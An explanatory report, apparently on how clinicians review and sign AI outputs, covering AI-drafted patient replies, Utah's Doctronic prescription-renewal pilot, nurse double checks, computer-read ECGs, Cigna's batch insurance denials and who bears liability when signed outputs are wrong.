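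But low usage doesn't prove that clinicians read the drafts and found errors. A clinician may prefer to phone the patient, or may need only a few words to reply. In New York, the AI drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. The 19.4% presumably counts only messages that received a reply, since otherwise staff would have used the draft in nearly every reply they sent. Physicians preferred shorter drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones, so some of the rejected drafts were probably accurate but too long.

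There is some evidence that clinicians do read the drafts. In one trial that Hu and colleagues reviewed, physicians with access to AI drafts spent more time reading messages, took just as long to reply and wrote longer replies. In examples from that trial, physicians kept the AI's pleasantries and changed the substance, which is roughly what a hospital would want from review. The drafts saved no time in that trial or in a separate pilot, but staff in the pilot reported less exhaustion, so drafts can be useful even when they need work.

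Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes how researchers there analyzed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. They compared AI-written replies with clinicians' real ones to estimate how much editing the AI's text would need. The AI replies were often too long, included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details and failed to ask follow-up questions.

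In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseated. The AI drafted a reply saying that the medicine might require changes to her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. Like the planted reply about a stomach bug, the draft gave sensible advice for the wrong problem, but this time the physician noticed. One example can't show how often physicians catch such errors, but it shows what a reviewer can add by thinking about the patient before accepting the text.

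The researchers did not measure how long clinicians spend editing. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that a draft brings a substantial benefit only if physicians change less than 30% of it, and says that changing 75% may take longer than writing from scratch. If he is right, busy physicians have a reason to discard poor drafts to save time, and doing so also protects patients.

That protection will probably weaken as drafts improve. The Dartmouth team found that adapting the AI to individual physicians' writing made its replies 33% more accurate and reduced the estimated editing by 26%. Physicians will presumably use more of the drafts when they read like their own writing, and they will have less reason to rewrite the text that contains the remaining errors. Patients could still be better off because the drafts would contain fewer errors. But a hospital could no longer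 rely on clinicians ignoring most of what the AI writes.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Doctronic, a telehealth company, has used AI to process prescription renewals in Utah since January 2026. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive rules for companies testing AI products, and it did so for this pilot. A patient proves their identity, submits a photo of the pill bottle or label and pays $4. The AI looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent health changes. It then either recommends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal or refers the patient to a physician. The service covers about 190 medicines. It can't start a new prescription, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled drug.

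The pilot is unusual because the state plans to withdraw physician review in stages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets them out:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
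| Three | Everyone after that | A monthly sample of 5–10%, afterwards |

Accounts differ on how many decisions must be reviewed. Medical Economics (2026) reports that physicians must review the first 250 decisions in each class of drug. The agreement covers nine classes, so this could mean up to 2,250 reviews before release. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in phase two, which would be a much weaker test than the agreement describes. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one.

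If the AI made a dangerous renewal once in every 500 cases, there would be about a 61% chance that the first 250 contained none, so even perfect reviewers could miss the danger. Reviewing 250 cases in each drug class is better, but could still miss a problem confined to one drug. Phase two covers more patients, but a physician in that phase may spot an error too late to stop the patient taking the medicine.

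### What "97% agreement" means

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They thought that 69% of the referrals were appropriate and 31% were overly cautious. For every 1,000 cases, that comes to:

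| AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 655 | 65, wanted more information |
| Refer to a physician | 193 | 87, thought it too cautious |

A 9% objection rate is good evidence that the physicians were not approving everything automatically. But they were working in a closely watched pilot and reporting to a company that has to send monthly data to the state, so they may have been more careful than a doctor working through an ordinary queue of renewals.

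Doctronic has publicly cited a higher figure, 97% agreement with human doctors. According to Fierce Healthcare, a second physician reviewed each renewal that the first had objected to, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. This method can only increase agreement, because no second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had approved. If second physicians had reviewed those too and objected to 9% of them, both physicians would have agreed with only 83% of the AI's recommendations.

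The second physicians rejected about two thirds of the first physicians' objections. The first physicians may have been too cautious, in which case review had a high wrong-correction rate and the second reviews spared patients needless delays. Or the second physicians may have approved renewals that should have waited for a blood test, in which case review had a low catch rate. The agreement figures are consistent with both explanations. According to presentation slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, but this is reassuring only if the reviewers were usually right.

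Doctronic may also use these judgments to make the AI less cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If the AI approved every case that physicians thought it had referred unnecessarily, its approval rate would rise from 72% to about 81%. The state's office said it wasn't rushing to see this happen.

*Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports more recent figures, for January to September, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the public radio station KUER published in October. Patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter. This is hard to reconcile with the 72% approval rate in May unless the two figures count different things. Many requests may have ended before the AI reached a decision, for example because an identity check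 failed or the patient gave up.

Both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI in 13 renewals flagged for safety concerns. If all 13 were among the fewer than 600 that the AI completed, that is at least 2.2%, close to the 3% implied by the May figures. At those rates, two physicians would have objected to 22 to 30 of every 1,000 renewals in phase three. A 5–10% sample would include one to three of these on average, after the prescriptions had gone to the pharmacy.

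Those objections may not have involved much danger. In the spring, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page for the pilot, said Doctronic's analyses rated the reported disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. But the agreement requires Doctronic to report only harm it knows about, and it may not hear about a patient who goes to hospital with kidney trouble and doesn't mention where their last renewal came from.

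### Who the reviewers were and what they could see

Doctronic's own physicians carried out the reviews behind the May results. Independent reviewers would be more convincing, because the company needs good results to move to the next phase. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, summarizes a commentary in which the health law scholar Michelle Mello criticized the lack of plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since started one that, according to Nonalgorithmic, relies on ten volunteer clinicians. The American College of Physicians has urged Utah's medical board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows they are safe.

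Independent reviewers won't solve the problem of missing information. In May, the physicians relied on what the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. A Surescripts record shows which medicines the patient has collected. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a full medical record might add, including laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and hospital discharge summaries. It acknowledges that a doctor may have stopped a drug or changed its dose while the pharmacy data still show the old prescription as active.

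If a patient forgets to mention such a change, the AI may recommend renewing the old dose, the physician who reads the patient's answers may agree, and the pilot would record a success. Jaiswal and colleagues wrote of the AI's safeguards in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" (quoted in Nonalgorithmic). A physician who sees only the AI's file also cannot act on missing data, but can ask for more, as physicians did in 9% of recommended renewals.

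According to the memorandum, the office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full record or arrange a free video visit with a clinician. It chose instead to have the company recommend these options and record why patients decline them. The office argued that a requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate. Without an AI renewal, some of them may run out of medicine, which can also be dangerous.

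The office also argued that the list of eligible medicines already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it weakened this argument in the same memorandum by proposing further precautions, sensible as they were. It proposed requiring a recent blood test for patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the list, and current laboratory results for those taking the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. It also proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list.

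### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service was running. It argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, check for side effects and new interactions, and confirm the medicine still works. Without this, it said, patients could remain on outdated treatment for months or years. Alan Smith, the board's chair, said at its March meeting that he feared nothing would happen "until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

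The state refused the next day, citing physician review. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that because a licensed physician reviewed every decision in phase one, the program was "already operating safely at the standard of care", meaning the care a reasonable clinician would give. The state invited the board to examine the pilot's data, including how often physicians agreed with the AI.

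Two weeks later, the state described ordinary renewals much less favorably in a memorandum. It wrote that in conventional primary care, a covering clinician often works through a queue of refill requests with "limited individualized review" of recent laboratory results or changes in the patient's health. Telehealth companies renew medicines for patients without their earlier records. In most states, including Utah, pharmacists can supply an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records. Requiring Doctronic to obtain full medical records would therefore hold it to a higher standard than many of its human competitors.

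This is a fair reply to the board, which compared the AI with the careful reassessment a renewal is supposed to involve. Patients need to know how the service compares with the renewal they would otherwise get. But the reply undermines the state's earlier assurance, because a physician's approval doesn't show that a renewal was safe if clinicians often approve refills with little review. By the memorandum's own account, precise national data on how closely clinicians review renewals are also limited, so this evidence can't show whether Doctronic's process is better or worse.

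The memorandum also acknowledges that its comparisons are imperfect. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them. Doctronic handles long-term treatment, where the patient's history matters most. A more useful test would have independent physicians with access to full records judge a mix of Doctronic's renewals and ordinary ones, without knowing the source of each. If ordinary renewals did no better, the board's objection would apply equally to renewals in its members' own clinics.

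### Whose name is on the prescription

Clinicians can usually be blamed for what they sign, but Utah's agreement with Doctronic partly removes that risk. The state's licensing division agreed not to discipline a Doctronic clinician whose only reliance on the AI is being the named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. As worded, this protects a clinician who only lends their name more clearly than one who also reviews the case. The agreement doesn't prevent patients from suing.

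Doctronic's terms of service could make suing harder. According to the state's May memorandum, they included a clause that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for claims about renewals, and its later slides list updated terms among the pilot's improvements. But at the end of August, Jaiswal and colleagues still described terms that limited damages and required individual arbitration.

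Federal oversight is also uncertain. Daniel Aaron, a law professor and doctor at the University of Utah, told KUER that the AI prescriber meets the federal definition of a medical device. Doctronic's executives would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether they had sought the FDA's permission. In phase one, a patient harmed by a renewal can at least identify a physician who was supposed to check it. In phase three, 90% or more of renewals may carry the name of a physician who never saw the case.

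## Older signature rules: double checks, computer-read heart tracings and insurance denials

Long before AI, clinicians were signing off on cases they had hardly looked at. Hospitals, laboratories and insurers have worked under rules that require a second look or a professional's approval for decades, long enough for outsiders to observe how people comply. The rules usually produced a signature but less often a real check, which happened mainly when the second person could see the evidence and had time to reach their own conclusion.

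### Double checks of medicines

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient gets them. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the order, works out the dose and inspects the syringe without hearing what the first nurse concluded. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect, for example by saying "this is five milligrams of morphine" while holding out the syringe. Two nurses who work separately are unlikely to make the same mistake, but a primed checker tends to look for confirmation and can accept the first nurse's error.

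In 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of these doses and included a flow chart showing how to do it. Nurses checked 36 (1.0%) independently and 3,296 (92.5%) after priming the second nurse. They skipped or didn't finish the check for the other 231. An auditor who only counted second signatures could have reported compliance of about 93%.

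A reviewer who did not know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared the observers' records with the patients' charts:

| Hospital policy | Errors per 100 doses, double-checked | Errors per 100 doses, not double-checked |
|---|---|---|
| Double check required | 72 | 71 |
| Double check optional | 29 | 37 |

These rates are so high because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except wrong timing. After adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and working conditions, they found no significant link between required checks and errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Optional checks were associated with 29% lower odds of an error.

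Only seven of the 416 optional checks were independent, so independence can't explain why they did better. A likelier reason is that nurses asked for a second look when they were unsure. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask. But so were nurses who weren't doing two tasks at once, and their undivided attention may have prevented some errors by itself. The result for required checks also has a weakness. It rests on a comparison with just 231 doses for which nurses skipped the check, and they may have had particular reasons for skipping it. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to tell whether independent checking, the procedure the hospital wanted, would have worked.

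Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. That is one error fewer for about every 1,160 medicines, which would take about 124 hours of a second nurse's time at the Sydney pace, though the two studies evidently counted errors very differently. This could be a good use of time for chemotherapy, but hardly for low-risk medicines such as vitamin drops.

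*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and judged three to be of good quality. One of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses complied. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. The review concluded that the evidence is insufficient. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* later overstated this conclusion, citing the review as showing that double-checking "is not an effective intervention".

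Simulations show that a double check can fail even when people carry it out. In one randomized trial, seven of 21 pairs of nurses assigned to double-check found the planted errors, compared with two of 22 pairs assigned to single-check. Double-checking helped, but two thirds of those pairs still missed the errors. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that staff made before the double check, when they could still have been stopped. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step together without noticing the error. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, another simulation, participants carried out a median of one of the seven items on the double-check list.

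In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute skipped checks mainly to interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms and having no second nurse free. They add that each nurse may count on the other to catch a mistake, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague. They recommend requiring double checks only in higher-risk situations and providing enough staff to do them properly.

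*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, seems to contradict this advice. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors compared with units that checked every drug. But units that made no such checks did not differ significantly from those that checked everything, which is odd if checking made the difference. Units with sicker babies or more honest reporting may have chosen to double-check only high-risk drugs.

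Signing an AI draft is a primed check by design, because the clinician sees the proposed answer before forming one. The Sydney nurses primed each other almost every time despite a clear policy against it, so an instruction to "review independently" probably won't change much by itself. Doctors could write their own answer first, as in the dermatology and pathology experiments, but that would lose most of the time the draft saves. The comparison with nurses may also make AI sign-off look safer than it is, because the second nurse checks a colleague's work, while the clinician signing an AI draft is often the only person who looks at it.

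### Heart tracings read by computer

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. For decades, ECG machines have printed a suggested diagnosis on the tracing, and a physician is supposed to confirm or correct it. One common suggestion is atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can cause strokes. Doctors often treat it with blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding, so a false reading can harm a patient with a normal heart rhythm.

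*Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bogun et al., 2004) examined 1,085 patients whose ECGs a computer had labeled as atrial fibrillation. For 382 of them, the label was wrong on at least one tracing. The physicians who ordered the tracings failed to correct the error for 92 of these 382 patients. Thirty-nine patients received inappropriate treatment, such as blood thinners or drugs to control heart rhythm, and 43 received a final diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation.

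In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019) asked the same question about primary care in one Swedish region and included atrial flutter, a related rhythm disorder. Experts re-read 988 ECGs from the first half of 2016. A conference abstract in *Digital medicine and e-health in primary care* reports that the computer was wrong on 89 (9%) and that physicians left 36 of those errors uncorrected.

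The catch rate was therefore about 76% of patients in the first study and 60% of tracings in the second, about twice the rate for planted errors in AI-drafted messages. Review in Sweden would have left fewer wrong diagnoses unless physicians also rejected more than 53 of the 899 correct readings. Physician confirmation clearly did some good here, but false labels that got through could lead to years of unnecessary treatment.

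Physicians probably did better with ECGs because the tracing is right beside the computer's reading. A trained reader can check it for signs of atrial fibrillation in a few seconds, without searching the record or remembering a conversation. The errors were also fairly common, at one in eleven in Sweden, which gave readers some reason to stay alert.

Both studies began with tracings on which the computer had reported an abnormal rhythm, so neither shows how often physicians notice an abnormal rhythm that the computer missed. The *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*, from Japan, says that such misses are less frequent than false alarms but can be serious. It describes several patients whose atrial fibrillation went untreated for many years because the computer had called their rhythm normal. In another case, a 71-year-old man's tracing at a community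 check-up plainly showed atrial fibrillation, but the computer gave a different, milder diagnosis and he was told to come back in a year.

ECG confirmation is a good guide to sign-off on AI that marks something a clinician can see, such as a lump on a scan, but a poor one for AI notes, where the evidence is a conversation that ended hours ago. It also doesn't apply to newer software that uses an ordinary-looking ECG to estimate a risk that no cardiologist can see in the tracing. A physician who signs that estimate can check little more than whether the tracing belongs to the right patient.

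### A daily limit on cervical slides

Laboratories look for early signs of cervical cancer by examining cells on glass slides. In the 1980s, American newspapers reported that some laboratories paid screeners by the slide and that overworked screeners were missing cancers. Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. Under the rules that followed, one person may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours and must spread them over at least eight hours. A screener who examines 100 slides in eight hours has an average of 4.8 minutes for each. Within that maximum, each laboratory must set a personal limit for every screener, based on performance, and reassess it at least every six months.

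The rules also require a pathologist to look at the slides a screener considers abnormal, and a qualified person to re-examine at least 10% of the cases that screeners call normal. The second requirement is especially useful because it can reveal errors in approved cases, which nobody would otherwise open again. A hospital could also re-examine a sample of signed AI notes.

A cap stops an employer from requiring the signature while cutting the time for the review. It doesn't guarantee that the screener pays attention during those 4.8 minutes, and it can't remove the tendency to miss rare findings. Regulators have also had to adapt it to automation. When imaging software selects parts of a slide and the screener examines only those, the slide counts as half, so one person can screen 200 in a day. This is reasonable if the software rarely overlooks abnormal cells, but the screener can't find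 any in the parts it leaves out.

A numerical limit works for slides because they are all very similar. AI outputs vary far more, so hospitals would need a separate limit for each type.

### Insurance denials signed in batches

American health insurers can refuse to pay for care that they consider medically unnecessary. Because this is a judgment about a patient's condition, many states require one of the insurer's doctors to review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. Regulators expect this doctor, usually called a medical director, to examine the patient's records, consult the coverage policy and apply clinical expertise. Review by a licensed professional is also meant to check the insurer's financial incentive to deny claims.

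ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 on how Cigna, one of the largest insurers, handled this requirement. Normally, a nurse screens a claim before a medical director reviews it, and a denial can cost a few hundred dollars to process. Cigna had therefore spent less by paying for cheap tests than it would have by denying them. The requirement for a doctor's review protected patients partly by making denials expensive, even for claims that no doctor looked at.

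Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", removed most of that expense. It checked each test against a list of diagnoses for which the company would pay, and medical directors then signed denials of the mismatched claims in batches. According to company documents, they denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours altogether. One medical director denied 121,000 of them, which would have taken nearly five years of working days at the cervical screeners' limit of 100 a day.

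When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. It had paid for all of these tests without review. In another document, it estimated that 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

One who did was Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose $350 blood test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. The second doctor had evidently considered more than a billing code and still decided badly, so more time for each review would not have prevented every bad denial.

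The 1.2-second figure is strong evidence that doctors weren't reviewing individual patients, but it doesn't show how many denials were wrong. Alan Muney, who led the system's development, said it simply let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny. He may be right about many of the mismatches. Measuring the error rate would require reviewing a random sample of the denied claims against the patients' records, including claims from the 95% of patients who were not expected to appeal.

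Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and doesn't deny anyone care, because the reviews take place after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, the company disputes the 1.2-second figure and maintains that its medical directors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". The system does seem far simpler than modern AI, but that makes little difference to whether the doctor's approval was a real check.

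Some medical directors did look closely, but a reviewer with the knowledge and formal authority to catch errors can still be punished for taking the time. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, who worked for Cigna for nearly 15 years. In one case, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the file and prevented an almost certain denial. She said that her bosses cared more about speed than accuracy, put her on a performance improvement plan and told her to work faster.

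### What the court has decided

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits. It also removed three of the six plaintiffs from the remaining claims, because Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had not processed their cases. The other three could pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members or violated California's unfair competition law.

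Cigna argued that it had kept its promise that a medical director would make the decision, because doctors used the system. The judge rejected the idea that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also reasoned that a doctor who spends an average of 1.2 seconds on each request cannot provide oversight. At that stage he had to accept the patients' allegations as true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Cigna's doctors worked this way. It does suggest that a court may examine who made a decision even when a doctor signed it.

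The case was still in progress in late August 2026. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), in which both sides asked for more time. They proposed 29 October as the date for the patients to seek permission to sue on behalf of a larger group. A similar case about PxDx is under way in Connecticut. Another lawsuit, over UnitedHealth's nH Predict algorithm, has survived a major challenge and forced the company to hand over internal information, according to Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026).

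### California's law on AI denials

California responded to insurers' use of AI with Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. It bars insurers from denying coverage based solely on an AI algorithm, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). In a statement published by the California State Senate, the bill's author promised that "the human element will always determine quality medical treatments".

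Before SB 1120, California already required that only a licensed physician or other health professional decide whether care is medically necessary, though DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024) lists this among the act's requirements. The patients suing Cigna rely on the earlier rule for denials made years before the act, and the provision quoted in the court's order has the same wording as the one in the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024). The provision specifies who may deny a request and what competence they need, but not how long they must spend or which records they must open. Cigna's doctors allegedly signed denials in batches while a rule very similar to SB 1120's was in force.

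The newer provisions on software may therefore matter more. They require an AI tool to consider the individual patient's clinical history and not rely solely on group data. A system that only matches billing codes would have trouble meeting that standard, whoever signs the result.

Insurers denied about a quarter of claims in California in the year before the law took effect, according to West Hawaii Today. A lower rate since then would not prove that insurers' doctors were reviewing claims more carefully, because insurers might have changed their coverage policies or treating doctors might have submitted better paperwork. A better test would compare how often outside reviewers overturned a random sample of denials from before and after January 2025, and how long medical directors spent on each. Judging by its monthly scorecards, Cigna already tracks how fast its doctors work.

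Insurers send patients a letter when they deny a claim, so patients at least know there is something to contest, but nobody notifies them when their doctor signs an inaccurate AI note.

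## Who is blamed when a signed output is wrong

If an inaccurate AI note harms a patient in the United States, the doctor who signed it is usually the easiest person to sue. In a malpractice claim, the patient must show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care (what a reasonable clinician would have done) and so caused an injury. Lawyers usually establish that standard through expert witnesses, and courts have often adopted medical societies' guidelines as the standard (Shachar, Baruch and King, *Encroachment on the Medical Profession*, 2026).

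Neither a bad outcome nor the use of AI is negligence by itself. In the case of the discontinued blood thinner, the patient's lawyer would argue that a reasonable doctor reads the medicine list before signing it. Blaming the AI scribe would not help the doctor much. According to Physician's Weekly's *Understanding AI's Potential Impact on Clinician Liability*, doctors are fully liable for notes they distribute under their own names and can't delegate that responsibility to an AI or a human scribe. The patient would still have to prove carelessness and harm, but a doctor who admits to signing the note unread has nearly conceded the carelessness.

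With AI advice, the doctor also has to decide whether to follow it. The law professor Nicholson Price and two colleagues worked through eight scenarios in *JAMA* in 2019, varying whether the AI recommended standard care, whether it was right for the patient and whether the physician followed it. The patient comes to harm in four of them:

| AI's advice | Physician's response | Liable for the injury? |
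|---|---|---|
| Standard care, right for this patient | Rejects it | Yes |
| Standard care, wrong for this patient | Follows it | No |
| Unusual care, right for this patient | Rejects it | No |
| Unusual care, wrong for this patient | Follows it | Yes |

AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reported that physicians are liable only if they depart from the standard of care and an injury results. On this analysis, the legally safest use of AI is to confirm what a physician would have done anyway. Richard Anderson, who runs the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the United States, similarly warns in KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026) that following AI advice that departs from the standard of care can put a physician in legal jeopardy.

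Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) notes that the standard of care may evolve to include AI, in which case a doctor who ignored good AI advice could be negligent.

The table also depends on everyone knowing what standard care would have been. They often do for a prescription, but no guideline can settle whether a gray patch on a particular scan is blood. Jurors have to decide whether a competent radiologist would have seen it, and if an AI flagged the patch, they have a reason to think one would have.

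### Why developers and hospitals are harder to sue

A patient who sues the developer usually has to prove that the product was defective or came with inadequate warnings. American courts have disagreed about whether software alone counts as a product. Evidence of a defect may be in training data and test results that only the developer has. Even with those, it can be hard to explain why a model was wrong about one patient.

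Under the "learned intermediary" doctrine, a manufacturer can generally meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor. The developer can also argue that the doctor's decision caused the injury. Sign-off strengthens both arguments because it creates a record that a qualified person approved the output after the developer told them to check it.

Hospitals are generally liable for their employees' negligence, but many doctors who work in American hospitals are not employees. A patient can also sue the hospital itself for choosing or monitoring a tool carelessly, but that requires evidence about what its managers knew, whereas the doctor's signature is already in the patient's record. In Medical Economics' *An unstable situation* (2026), Anderson says that courts are used to suits against doctors and hospitals but have almost no precedents for holding an AI liable for its mistakes.

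Vendors also protect themselves by contract. Ross Koppel and David Kreda described the practice in *JAMA* in 2009, in contracts for electronic record systems. "Hold harmless" clauses made hospitals and clinicians bear the cost of software faults, even when they had followed the vendor's instructions. An indemnification clause can also require the hospital to cover the vendor's losses if a patient sues.

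Such a contract doesn't normally remove the rights of a patient who never agreed to it, but it determines who pays. A vendor has less reason to prevent mistakes if its customers pay for them.

Contract terms can also affect the patient's case. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death suit in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its license left final medical decisions to doctors. Almost any vendor whose product requires sign-off could include the same term in its license. But the ruling doesn't bind courts in other states, and a judge might treat a tool differently if doctors had no realistic way to check its output. Companies that deal directly with patients, as Doctronic does in Utah, can also limit their liability in their terms of service.

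Legal experts disagree about whether developers will stay this well protected. Straight Arrow News' *Move fast and heal things?* quotes an expert who says that AI developers can't be made liable, "at least at the moment". Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. But Hilbert was speaking about AI in general, and rulings against other AI companies may not carry over to medicine, where a licensed professional with their own duty to the patient usually stands between the software and the injury.

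### The crumple zone and the liability sink

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called the person who takes the blame for an automated system a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's 2019 account, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude suddenly had to control the aircraft. They made serious errors, and 228 people died. Elish argues that public accounts concentrated on those errors and gave less attention to a design that left the pilots poorly prepared to take over.

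Tom Lawton and colleagues made a legal version of the argument in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024). In the usual arrangement they consider, an AI makes a recommendation and a clinician accepts or rejects it. This can reduce the clinician's part to a quick sense check while leaving them legally accountable for the decision. The clinician then becomes a "liability sink", taking on responsibility for recommendations they can't fully understand or control.

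Elish focuses mainly on how people explain a failure, and Lawton and colleagues on who is legally liable. The two can differ, since newspapers may blame a software company for an injury while the court orders the doctor's insurer to pay. There is some evidence that public opinion doesn't favor doctors either. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. They argued that because people see the operator as controlling the technology, "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator".

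Whether too much blame shifts to the operator depends on what the operator could have done. A doctor who spoke to the patient an hour ago and signs a note listing the wrong medicine could have corrected the error in seconds. Calling that doctor a crumple zone would excuse ordinary carelessness. But a doctor checking one patient's score, however carefully, could not discover from it that the model underestimates risk in a whole group of patients.

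Price develops this point in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), a law review article that first appeared in 2025. He describes three levels of oversight: regulators and professional bodies test products centrally, hospitals test them locally, and the clinician makes sure the AI works for the patient in the room. The clinician also has to catch whatever the first two levels miss. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), Price says smaller and poorer hospitals often lack the staff for local testing, so their clinicians have to make up for the missing tests.

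One of Price's examples is software that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where researchers developed it but failed at others, because it had learned to recognize features of the original hospital's surroundings. A doctor elsewhere would see only a plausible reading of one X-ray. The racial makeup of the data was disclosed for fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020, so most doctors could not have looked up whether a tool had been trained on data from patients like theirs. According to Michigan Law's summary, Price thinks clinicians are often unavailable to oversee AI, ineffective at it, or both.

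Yet some rules give individual doctors this job. The final version of a federal anti-discrimination rule, first proposed in 2022, requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. The AMA opposed the rule.

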